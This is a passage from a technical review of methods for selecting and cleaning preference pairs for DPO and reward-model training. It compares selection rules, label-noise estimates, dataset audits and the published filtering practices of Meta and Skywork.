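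Removing pairs with extreme implicit gaps had almost no effect by itself on these two models. LossDiff, which compares each pair with the validation data, accounts for most of the gain, although combining the scores worked best. On the smaller Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters), filtering by the implicit gap alone improved results by about 5 to 9 points on the same two tests. The case for choosing pairs of medium difficulty, as measured by the implicit gap, is therefore weaker for the larger models.

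The method still works fairly well with a poor validation set. Reversing 40% of the validation labels lowered Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 87.1% to 80.4%, which was still 2 points higher than the win rate from training on the full set.

Zhang and colleagues also compared LossDiff-IRM with other methods. It scored highest on all four tests with Llama, but only on Arena-Hard with Qwen3. RS-DPO, which generates new responses instead of selecting existing pairs, beat it on AlpacaEval (74.1% to 71.5%) and on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions (71.9% to 67.2%). On UltraFeedback's test prompts, a method called alignment potential beat it by half a point.

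Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 with SLiC, a loss that ignores a pair once its gap exceeds a fixed margin. Selecting pairs by external reward gap also scored higher on Vicuna-Bench, by 63.4% to 61.1%, and on Arena-Hard, by less than 0.1 points.

### Does each model need its own selection?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a pair depends on the model. The sets of pairs that LossDiff-IRM selected for two Pythia models were more similar than those it selected for models from different families. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval from 78.4% to 81.1% but left Qwen's unchanged.

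However, low overlap alone does not show that each model needs its own selection, because two models might select different pairs that are equally useful to both. A direct test would train each model on the pairs selected for the other. Gao and colleagues did something similar when they used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, and they mostly found a modest loss of performance. Qi and colleagues saw little effect from changing the helper model.

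The overlap also needs to be compared with chance, since two random selections of 64% of the data would share about 64% of their pairs. The same is true of the overlap between the pairs selected by LossDiff-IRM and by exact influence, which was 77% to 78% after one epoch of training and 67% after five. If each selection contained about 64% of the pairs, the 67% overlap would be barely better than chance. Even so, training Pythia-410M, the smallest model, on either selection gave about the same results.

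### Alignment potential

The methods so far use only the model's own judgement of each pair, or compare it with a validation set. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) also uses a reward model. It starts from the DPO result that the ideal policy's implicit reward gap equals the true reward gap. If the reward model's gap $R$ estimates the true gap well, $R-m$ measures how far the policy's implicit gap $m$ still has to move on a pair.

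This difference is largest when the reward model strongly supports a label and the policy strongly rejects it, which can also happen when the reward model is wrong. In one such example, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the policy preferred the correct one by 5.5. The difference is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. To avoid such pairs, Huang and colleagues ignore the signs of both gaps:

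$$\text{alignment potential} = |R| - |m|.$$

The example now scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably more often in the top tenth of pairs ranked by this formula than in the top tenth ranked by the signed difference.

Pairs score highest when the external gap is large and the policy is undecided. BeeS, by contrast, favours pairs with large gaps of both kinds. Because the score ignores the sign of $m$, it is also low when the policy is confidently wrong and the label is right, even though the policy has a lot to learn from such pairs.

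Ignoring the sign of $R$ makes no difference in the datasets that Huang and colleagues used, because a reward model labelled them, which makes $R$ always positive. With human labels, it could be a serious problem, because a pair would score equally highly whether its label strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the reward model.

The ranking also depends on $\beta$. Suppose one pair has an external gap of 4 and the policy's log-probabilities have shifted by 30 towards the chosen response, while another has an external gap of 2 and a shift of 5. At $\beta=0.01$, their scores are 3.7 and 1.95, so the first pair ranks higher. At $\beta=0.1$, the scores are 1.0 and 1.5, and the order reverses. A very small $\beta$ in effect selects the pairs with the largest external gaps, while a very large $\beta$ selects those with implicit gaps closest to zero. The score is also of little use before preference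 training begins, because every implicit gap is then zero.

Huang and colleagues tested the score on pairs whose responses came from the models being trained, and trained on the top 40%. This worked better than selecting pairs at random or by either gap alone, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. In their tests, models trained on pairs selected by alignment potential scored 80.9% on AlpacaEval with Llama and 71.1% with Qwen, which was 2.5 and 7.3 points higher than training on the full data. LossDiff-IRM did much better than alignment potential on Llama but only slightly better on Qwen.

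### Filtering pairs during training

All of these methods score the dataset before the main training run. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead presents RAPPO, which filters each batch during training, so it needs no helper models and adds only a few lines of code. RAPPO is meant for cases where the reference model ranks many pairs wrongly and ambiguous pairs dominate the gradient.

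For each batch, RAPPO finds the pairs where the reference model's probability for the chosen response, divided by its probability for the rejected one, is at most a threshold $\tau$, usually 1. Of these, it discards the $q$ pairs with the highest current loss, then trains on the rest of the batch. RAPPO always keeps a pair that the reference model ranks correctly, however high its loss, so it is more cautious than Selective DPO, which discards any pair with a high enough loss.

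The probability of a whole response usually falls with each additional token, so the reference model tends to "misrank" pairs whose chosen response is much longer than the rejected one. RAPPO may therefore work partly by removing pairs that reward length. Response length would also explain why the exact threshold matters so little, since few pairs of long responses have a probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, and moving $\tau$ within that range barely changes the groups.

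In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on controlled text generation, RAPPO cut toxicity from 6.3% with DPO to between 2.3% and 2.6%. It also raised the average reward score from 1.55 to between 1.66 and 1.68. Discarding one pair from each batch of 32 gave most of this gain in reward. Discarding four gave the highest reward, and discarding eight lowered it to 1.64.

Reducing the batch size from 32 to 16 raised the score of SimPO, the baseline in that comparison, from 1.55 to 1.66, as much as discarding one pair per batch did. RAPPO still helped at the smaller batch size, where its best score was 1.75.

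On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related comparisons, Zhu and colleagues report a helpfulness score 34.8% higher than DPO's and a harmlessness score 21.0% lower. They present both as improvements, so a lower harmlessness score presumably means less harm.

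## Comparing selection rules under the same conditions

Studies of selection rules differ in their models, datasets, training recipes and the share of pairs they keep. When two studies reach opposite conclusions, any of these differences could be the reason. A few recent studies hold most of the conditions fixed and change only the rule.

### Easy and hard pairs with a trusted reward model

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues aim to isolate the effect of difficulty. They define difficulty by the external reward gap, so a pair with a large gap is easy. They assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as correct, and vary the difficulty of the data used to train reward models and to run DPO and GRPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces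 those that score above the group's average.

Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones, particularly for smaller base models, even when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute, though finding the easy pairs still requires scoring every pair.

If the oracle also decides the labels, none of them are wrong, so large gaps must help for some reason other than cleaner labels. One possible reason is that the chosen responses in easy pairs tend to be better. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the gap itself.

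In a simplified setting with exact preference probabilities, a theorem by Huang and colleagues compares random sampling with always training on the pair whose implicit gap is furthest from its true gap. The second rule needs less than half as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Every implicit gap is zero before training, so this rule starts with the pairs that have the largest true gaps, which are the easy ones. Once the policy has learned them, other pairs become more useful. The theorem therefore supports starting with easy pairs, but not training on them alone.

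*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) takes a similar position. It divides UltraFeedback into three subsets by the difference between the paired responses' ratings. The subset with the largest differences gave the highest win rates on AlpacaEval 2, both raw and length-controlled, and the subset with the smallest gave the lowest. The paper proposes training on the pairs in order, from the largest difference to the smallest. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) also favour large differences. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, they found that filtering for them improved both reward models and the policies trained with those models.

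### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compare a wider range of methods. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets. For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tune Llama-3-8B on the chosen responses and then train it with DPO for one epoch, so cleaning affects the supervised stage as well as DPO. They compare the result with a model trained in the same way on the original data.

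Ten of the methods are five ways of flagging suspect pairs, each in one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that flips their labels:

- GPT-4o scores both responses, and flags the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
- Eight models trained on the dataset itself estimate the reward gap, and the 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest average gap are suspect.
- Six public reward models vote, and a pair is suspect only if all six disagree with its label.
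- The same six models vote, but four votes are enough.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps to predict each response, and the pairs with the lowest difference between chosen and rejected are suspect.

The other three methods only remove data. One applies the prompt measure to the chosen response alone. The remaining two ignore the responses and labels and keep 6,000 prompts, selected because they are complex or cover many topics.

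The table shows the average score of each trained policy's responses, as rated by a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for removing the suspect pairs and the second is for flipping them.

| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
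| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Prompt measure, difference | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |
| Prompt measure, chosen only | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
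| Varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. UltraFeedback benefited least, with only three of the 13 methods giving any improvement.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses to 200 test prompts, and measured how often the policy trained on cleaned data won or tied. Cleaning looks much better by this measure, with a rate above 50% in 45 of the 52 cases. But because ties count as successes, two equally good policies that tie on 20% of prompts would each get 60%, so a rate above 50% doesn't by itself show that cleaning helped. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing pairs by unanimous vote gave a rate of 52.5% even though the average reward fell by almost half.

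The majority vote flags every pair that the unanimous vote flags, plus others. Removing only the unanimously flagged pairs lowered the reward from 6.3 to 3.3, while removing all the pairs flagged by the majority vote raised it to 8.5. Label errors alone can hardly explain this. The prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF are meant to be harmful, so perhaps the average reward depends heavily on whether the policy refuses to answer. The difference could also be chance variation between runs, since Yeh and Li give one result per setting.

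### Removing suspect pairs or flipping them

Removing suspect pairs gave a higher average reward than flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, and flipping their labels doesn't help. Some of the other flagged pairs had been labelled correctly.

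The earlier calculation for pairs with negative gaps also applies when every label that differs from a model's prediction is flagged. The table extends it to other error rates and to a more accurate model, and gives the share of flagged labels that are wrong.

| Wrong labels in the dataset | Model is right 75% of the time | Model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% |
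| 20% | 43% | 69% |

Flipping the flagged pairs reduces errors only when more than half of them are mislabeled, which requires both an accurate model and a noisy dataset. Removing them lowers the proportion of wrong labels in every case shown, although it also discards correctly labeled pairs. In PrefCleanBench, a mistaken flip did additional harm because the supervised stage then trained the model to imitate the worse response.

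Yeh and Li's explanation for why the majority vote beat GPT-4o is less convincing. They found that the two disagreed mostly on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, including pairs where both were harmful. They suggest that GPT-4o keeps about half of these pairs by chance, while six models give mixed votes and are more likely to remove them. But if six models guessed independently, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than a single guessing judge. The committee may instead have done better because it was more accurate on the other pairs.

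### Which gains carried over

Yeh and Li tested two of the better methods, removal by majority vote and selecting complex prompts, with eight training algorithms. Majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and selecting complex prompts raised it in 25. Without cleaning, robust DPO, which corrects for randomly flipped labels, did worse than ordinary DPO on all four datasets. Majority-vote cleaning improved it on all four. This suggests that the flagged pairs have problems other than random flips. However, Yeh and Li list only one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all the algorithms, and these may not suit each of them.

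With DPO and five base models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, selecting data by majority vote raised the reward in 15 of 20 cases, while selecting complex prompts raised it in only 10. The majority vote's five failures were all on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, and its gains on those datasets were small. On HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, it raised the reward for every model, by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

Label noise may explain some of this difference, since a single crowdworker labelled each HH pair, whereas several people judged each HelpSteer2 pair. But HH and PKU-SafeRLHF also combine helpfulness with harmlessness, and these two goals can favour opposite responses to the same prompt. The reward models may have helped by ranking such pairs consistently, even where the original label was reasonable.

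### Why studies disagree about gaps

Most studies that measure the external gap find that large gaps are better than small ones. Findings on implicit gaps conflict more, partly because papers use the same words for different rules. Suppose five pairs have implicit gaps of −5, −0.3, 0.2, 1 and 4, and each rule keeps two pairs.

| Rule | Gaps of the pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Lowest signed gap | −5, −0.3 |
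| Closest to zero | −0.3, 0.2 |
| Smallest positive gap | 0.2, 1 |
| Largest gap | 1, 4 |

The first three rules all select "small" gaps but define "small" differently. Qi and colleagues select the lowest signed gaps, although their theory supports selecting the smallest positive ones. Huang and colleagues compare alignment potential with other rules, including one that selects the gaps closest to zero.

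Huang and colleagues also used a different measure. Because DPO's implicit gaps start at zero, they used SimPO's difference in average log-probability per token, which shows which response is already more probable under the model. Their pairs were also unusual, because a reward model had scored several responses to each prompt and picked the pair. A pair near zero on their measure can still differ clearly in quality. They found that selecting such pairs helped, whereas Deng and colleagues found that training on pairs with implicit gaps near zero gave results 3 to 6 points worse than training on random pairs, on all three of their datasets.

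The findings conflict most directly on pairs with negative gaps. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps gave win rates of 20% to 37%, compared with 47% to 84% for random pairs. Yet Qi and colleagues found that choosing pairs with the lowest signed gap, a rule that ranks these same pairs first, did slightly better than random selection.

Model size can't explain the conflict, because both groups also trained 8-billion-parameter models on about 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, roughly the same share of the data, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. Compared with random selection, selecting the pairs with the largest implicit gaps raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points for Deng and colleagues' base model, while selecting those with the lowest gaps raised it by 0.9 points for Qi and colleagues' model.

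A more likely cause is the helper model that measured the gaps. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a very negative gap indicates a pair that contradicts most of the others. Qi and colleagues used an existing model that had been through several rounds of DPO on other data. Its gaps may depend more on features such as length, and the pairs they selected from the Skywork dataset were about 7% longer than average. If its gaps are only weakly related to which labels are wrong, selecting the pairs with the lowest gaps would be fairly close to selecting at random. That would explain the small effect on policies, but not why the same rule beat random selection by up to 4 points for reward models. Testing both rules with both helper models would settle much of this.

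Rules that favour negative gaps do worse with a better helper, because more of its disagreements with the labels are real errors. In the table of flagged labels, when one label in five is wrong, 69% of the better helper's disagreements are real errors, compared with 43% of the weaker helper's. These rules are less risky on a cleaner dataset. With 5% wrong labels and the weaker helper, 86% of the negative pairs are labelled correctly and may be worth learning from.

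Selection by external reward gap should work better with a better reward model. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) compares this method with selection by preference variance, which measures how much a model's estimated preferences vary across pairs of responses to a prompt. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on high-variance prompts worked better on both HH and WebGPT, a set of human comparisons. Reward-gap selection fell much further behind with a 1-billion-parameter reward model than with one of 3 or 8 billion. A study that finds little benefit from large gaps may therefore be using a poor reward model.

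The share of pairs kept can matter as much as the score, because a score that is harmless for trimming a dataset can give very poor results when used to choose a small part of it. Deng and colleagues' 11% win rate on HH came from selecting a small part of the data with a version of PrefCleanBench's prompt measure. Keeping the pairs at the opposite extreme gave 65%, still well below the 84% for random pairs. When Yeh and Li used the same kind of measure to remove between 10% and 40% of HH, the average reward stayed within about 0.2 points of the original.

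Model size probably has some influence. Wibisono and colleagues found the clearest advantage for easy pairs in small models, and Gao and colleagues, who developed Selective DPO, found that larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs.

The results that favour a middle range are easier to reconcile with the others. The best pairs in Xiao and colleagues' experiments still had a large external gap, though not the largest available. LossDiff-IRM's gains on the larger models came mainly from comparing pairs with validation data, so they provide little evidence about medium implicit gaps.

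### Training length and weak baselines

Training on a subset usually takes fewer steps, and the difference is unusually large in PrefCleanBench. With one epoch and a batch size of 64, DPO takes about 2,500 steps on the full HH dataset and about 94 on 6,000 pairs. The model trained on complex prompts may have done better partly because it trained less. Yeh and Li did not test a random subset of the same size, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the choice of prompts.

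*On the Role of Preference Variance* handles this problem more carefully. The full-data model was trained for two epochs and tested every 2,000 steps. Its length-controlled win rate reached a high of 32.5% after about 64% of the data and was the same at the end of training. A model trained on a selected 10% of the pairs reached 34.3%. Overtraining on the full dataset therefore can't explain the difference, at least at the chosen learning rate.

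Fixing the number of epochs favours a small subset if the full-data run overfits, and favours the full dataset if the subset run stops too early. Fixing the number of steps trains the model on each selected pair many more times. Neither comparison is neutral, so a convincing study would report both.

Baselines can also be weak for other reasons, as the DPO scores in the Selective DPO comparison may have been. Results can differ greatly even for the same model before preference training. Qi and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 2.6% on AlpacaEval 2 for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, while Pan and colleagues report 12.7%. Differences in prompt formatting, sampling or the judge could all contribute. The gap is larger than most of the gains from selection, so comparing win rates between papers is risky.

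### Thresholds, judges and chance

Several research groups chose how many pairs to keep using the same benchmark on which they reported results. Gao and colleagues did this with AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and Qi and colleagues used RewardBench to conclude that keeping 10% to 15% of the pairs is best. For the methods that need a threshold, Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best result for each dataset.

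Picking the best of four results exaggerates the benefit even if the threshold makes no difference. With 200 test prompts and a true win-or-tie rate of 65%, the standard error is about 3.4 points, and the best of four independent results would be about 3.5 points too high on average. When removing pairs by reward gap, Yeh and Li also chose which threshold to report by different measures, using the highest win-or-tie rate on UltraFeedback and the highest average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF.

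On UltraFeedback, the average reward fell every time a larger share of the data was removed, from 4.11 with no cleaning to 3.73 with 40% removed. The reason may be that the eight models used to measure this gap had been trained on the same pairs, so they could have learned some of the wrong labels. Selective DPO avoids this problem by scoring each pair with models that weren't trained on it.

Selection and evaluation can also share a bias. If a selection rule and a judge both favour detailed answers, the judge will prefer the resulting policy whether or not people would. In PrefCleanBench, the majority vote of reward models came first on all four datasets when another reward model scored the policies. When GPT-4o judged them, it came first only on HelpSteer2, and selecting complex prompts did better on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li mostly confirmed the reward-model results with two further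 reward models, but one of these belongs to the same family as one of the voting models.

Using the same model to filter data and judge policies doesn't guarantee that filtering will appear to help, though. Yeh and Li used the same version of GPT-4o, with the same prompt, for both tasks. Policies trained on data from which GPT-4o had removed suspect pairs won or tied only 49% of comparisons on HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. They also compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 50 HH examples and found high agreement. This supports using GPT-4o as a judge for HH, but the check covered only one cleaning method.

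An oracle reward model raises the same concern if it both ranks the pairs by difficulty and scores the trained policies, because its biases then affect both the data and the result. Having people or an unrelated model judge the policies would show how much of the advantage remains.

Many differences between rules are also small enough to be due to chance, particularly when each result comes from one training run. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection of pairs for online DPO, in which the policy generates new responses during training, and reports the mean and variance over several random seeds. It finds that random selection is hard to beat with modern language models. This result may not carry over to offline datasets, which may contain many old labelling errors, but the same comparison over several seeds would work there.

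## What real datasets and published training recipes show

The noise already in real datasets is much harder to measure than noise researchers add on purpose. A common estimate is that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues, who ran the experiments with simulated labellers, collected the figures behind this estimate from earlier studies. All of these figures are disagreement rates, the share of pairs on which two judges gave different answers. The table shows some of them.

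| Dataset | Who disagreed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Two people | 19–37% |
| MT-Bench | A language model and a person | 15–34% |
| TL;DR | A reward model and a person | 21–27% |
| HH | A language model and a person | About 30% |
| WebGPT | A reward model and a person | 35% |
| Meta's own data | Meta's reward models and a person | 36–37% |
| Meta's own data | GPT-4 and a person | 41–42% |

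### What the noise rates measure

The MT-Bench figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions. When two people judged the same pair of answers and both picked a winner, they disagreed 19% of the time. The 37% figure includes votes for a tie, so it also counts cases where one person chose a tie and the other picked a winner. Preference pairs usually have no tie label, so the 19% figure is a better guide to how often a second person would reverse a label.

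The share of wrong labels differs from the disagreement rate. If two people each independently pick the worse response with probability $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$. Under this assumption, a 19% disagreement rate implies an error rate of about 11%, and the 27% rate among the TL;DR researchers implies about 16%. The true error rates could be higher if people tend to make the same mistakes.

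When one of the judges is a model, its mistakes add to the disagreement rate. If a model labels 75% of pairs correctly, a person labels 85% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32.5% of pairs, although only 15% of the person's labels are wrong.

The highest rates in the table come from the data Meta collected for *Llama 2* (2023). Meta's annotators also rated how much better their preferred response was. The helpfulness reward model scored the rejected response higher in 19% of the pairs where annotators had called their choice "significantly better", and in 45% of the pairs where they had called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Much of the apparent noise therefore comes from close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

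### Why people disagree

Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs that people had made mistakes. When someone's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed that person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. Some of those willing to change may have been deferring to GPT-4, so errors probably explain only a minority of these disagreements.

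In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of LossDiff-IRM, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting disagreements in which everyone's preference was slight. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

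The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The table lists some of the main causes and the share of disagreements in which each appeared.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
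| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row comes closest to careless labelling. It covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts, that some annotators may have missed. No category covers an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. The study shows that most disagreements have a plausible explanation, but most pairs of responses differ in length or format anyway, so carelessness could still have caused some of the disagreements.

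*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, and finds that the typical annotator treats similar prompts inconsistently. Dropping a few unreliable annotators would therefore leave much of the inconsistency.

### Audits of HH and UltraFeedback

HH contains many pairs whose responses are similar in quality. According to *SEAL* (2024), 78% of the chosen responses are helpful, compared with 70% of the rejected ones, and 94% are harmless, compared with 90%. So both responses are harmless in at least 83% of pairs.

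Estimates of the number of wrong labels in HH vary with the auditor. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. In a check with models from three providers, at least two models agreed on only 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in their threshold for calling a label wrong. Labels were wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, so the search did find pairs that were more likely to be mislabeled.

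*Elephant in the Room* (2024) presents a cleaned version of HH. Of the 72,652 pairs in its training set, 29% are marked "opposite", presumably because the cleaning reversed their labels. The researchers also removed 2,368 pairs as too vague, because even people would struggle to say which response was better.

Preference datasets can have problems other than wrong labels. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) found that quality problems in HH, together with flaws in the concept of harm behind it, can make models behave less safely towards some demographic groups. Checking the preference labels would not correct a flawed concept of harm.

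*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) audited UltraFeedback and four other public datasets with a separate reward model. The reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, ORPO and TuluDPO (the preference data for the open model Tülu 3). This is consistent with what Cho and colleagues found on UltraFeedback, where another reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels.

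Datasets with similar agreement rates still differed in usefulness. Before DPO, a Llama-3.1-8B model averaged 50.1 on 14 benchmarks. Training on TuluDPO raised this to 54.0, compared with 51.4 for UltraFeedback and 50.4 for HelpSteer. The datasets also differ in size and prompts, so the share of doubtful labels alone is a poor guide to how well a dataset will work.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources by keeping pairs with good prompts, useful tasks and labels that matched the reward model's scores. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. They found that filtering by prompt quality alone or by reward alone was not enough. Some of the gain may come from combining five sources rather than from removing bad pairs.

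### What a filter may discard

When people's preferences differ, a filter can remove the views of a minority. If 70% of people prefer detailed answers and 30% prefer short ones, a Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's labels learns a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ in favour of detail. Four independent annotators would all prefer the detailed answer 24% of the time and the short one 0.8% of the time, so keeping only unanimous pairs raises the majority's share of the labels from 70% to 97% and the learned gap to about 3.4. A reward model that has learned the majority's preference would give the minority's labels negative gaps, so a filter that drops negative gaps would remove them all.

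Some common datasets are already filtered. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement and has about 10,000 pairs, compared with about 12,000 in the full set that Zhang and colleagues studied. Anyone who tests a selection method on the public version therefore starts with filtered data.

Selecting pairs with large reward gaps doesn't reliably avoid disputed pairs. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 for pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 for pairs where they disagreed most strongly, and 0.86 for pairs that most of them called a tie. Many disputed pairs would therefore pass the filter, and the policy would learn only one side's answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the more general point that the way researchers combine labels determines which valid answers a model can learn from.

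Standard tests may not reveal this loss. Zhang and colleagues found that language model judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree. A better test would be to train one policy with the filter and one without, then ask the annotators who had been in the minority to compare the two policies' responses.

A filter that kept only confidently ranked pairs would probably also lose many hard safety cases, such as choices between two unsafe responses, while keeping most of the clear ones. In 18% of the pairs in Meta's safety data for Llama 2, the chosen response was safe and the other was unsafe. The safety reward model ranked 94% of these correctly, but only 57% of pairs with two safe responses and 60% of pairs with two unsafe ones. Meta excluded every pair in which annotators had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer responses.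 Some of those labels were probably mistakes, but in other cases the annotators may have been objecting to a needless refusal.

The toxicity filter used to make the cleaned version of HH removed 903 of 2,307 pairs (39%) from a harmlessness subset, but only 18 of 2,341 (0.8%) from a helpfulness subset. It therefore removed many of the examples that could teach a model how to respond when users try to provoke bad behaviour.

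A strict quality filter can also remove difficult prompts. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes filtering its supervised fine-tuning data for code, keeping only answers that an earlier Llama 3 model had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many challenging prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Filtering preference pairs by the quality of the chosen response could cause the same problem.

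### Meta's switch from offsets to selection

A developer's report can show that a practice works in a large training run, but seldom that it caused an improvement, because developers usually change many things between models. Reports also cover only part of the industry because, as Djuhera and colleagues point out, most developers of frontier models don't disclose their preference pairs.

For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta trained the reward models with an offset that depended on the annotator's rating, from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for the closest pairs. This raised average accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs from 62.5% to 63.0%. Tripling the offsets gave 62.9%, with slightly better accuracy on the clearest pairs and worse on the closest. The offset also pushed reward scores towards extremes, and Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

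Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, so the share of near-ties rose sharply. A fixed rule for filtering out near-ties would therefore discard a larger share of the later batches.

Meta used such a rule for Llama 3 in 2024. Annotators again chose among four ratings, and Meta trained both the reward model and the DPO policy only on pairs with the top two, "significantly better" and "better". Meta also dropped the offset because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew. Meta's account of the preference data doesn't give the number of pairs discarded or compare the result with training on all the pairs.

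Meta also collected new pairs in each of six rounds, used only the latest batches for DPO, added a loss on the chosen responses and averaged several trained models. Llama 3's performance therefore shows that a developer can discard near-ties and still train a strong model, but not that discarding them helped. Offsets have not become common elsewhere either. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), using the strength of preferences in training has not become standard practice.

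### Skywork's filter for 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, give a much fuller account of their filter and test its parts. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models. The method has two stages:

1. People carefully check a small set of pairs, and language models label more pairs with similar human-checked examples as a guide. The researchers train a reward model on the results, look for new pairs similar to those it gets wrong, and repeat the process eight times. This stage covers about 1 million pairs.
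2. For the remaining pairs, the best reward model from the first stage checks each label. If it disagrees, language models decide. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provides a further check.

The rule accepts a label if the reward model gives it a probability above 0.5, which happens whenever the model scores the preferred response higher than the other. Unlike Meta's rule for Llama 3, it can keep pairs of responses that are close in quality, as long as their labels seem right.

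The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on an early version of the data, at the start and after the eighth round of the first stage.

| Training data | Start | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels flipped | 73.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
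| Filtered by models alone, rejected labels flipped | 70.5 | 74.5 |

Filtering with human guidance added almost 7 points by the eighth round, and flipping the rejected labels added another 4. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, flipping usually did worse than removal. The results probably differ because some filters find wrong labels more accurately than others. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample from their second stage, people agreed with 92% of the flips, compared with 57% to 61% for flips chosen by older reward models. Without human guidance, flipping made almost no difference.

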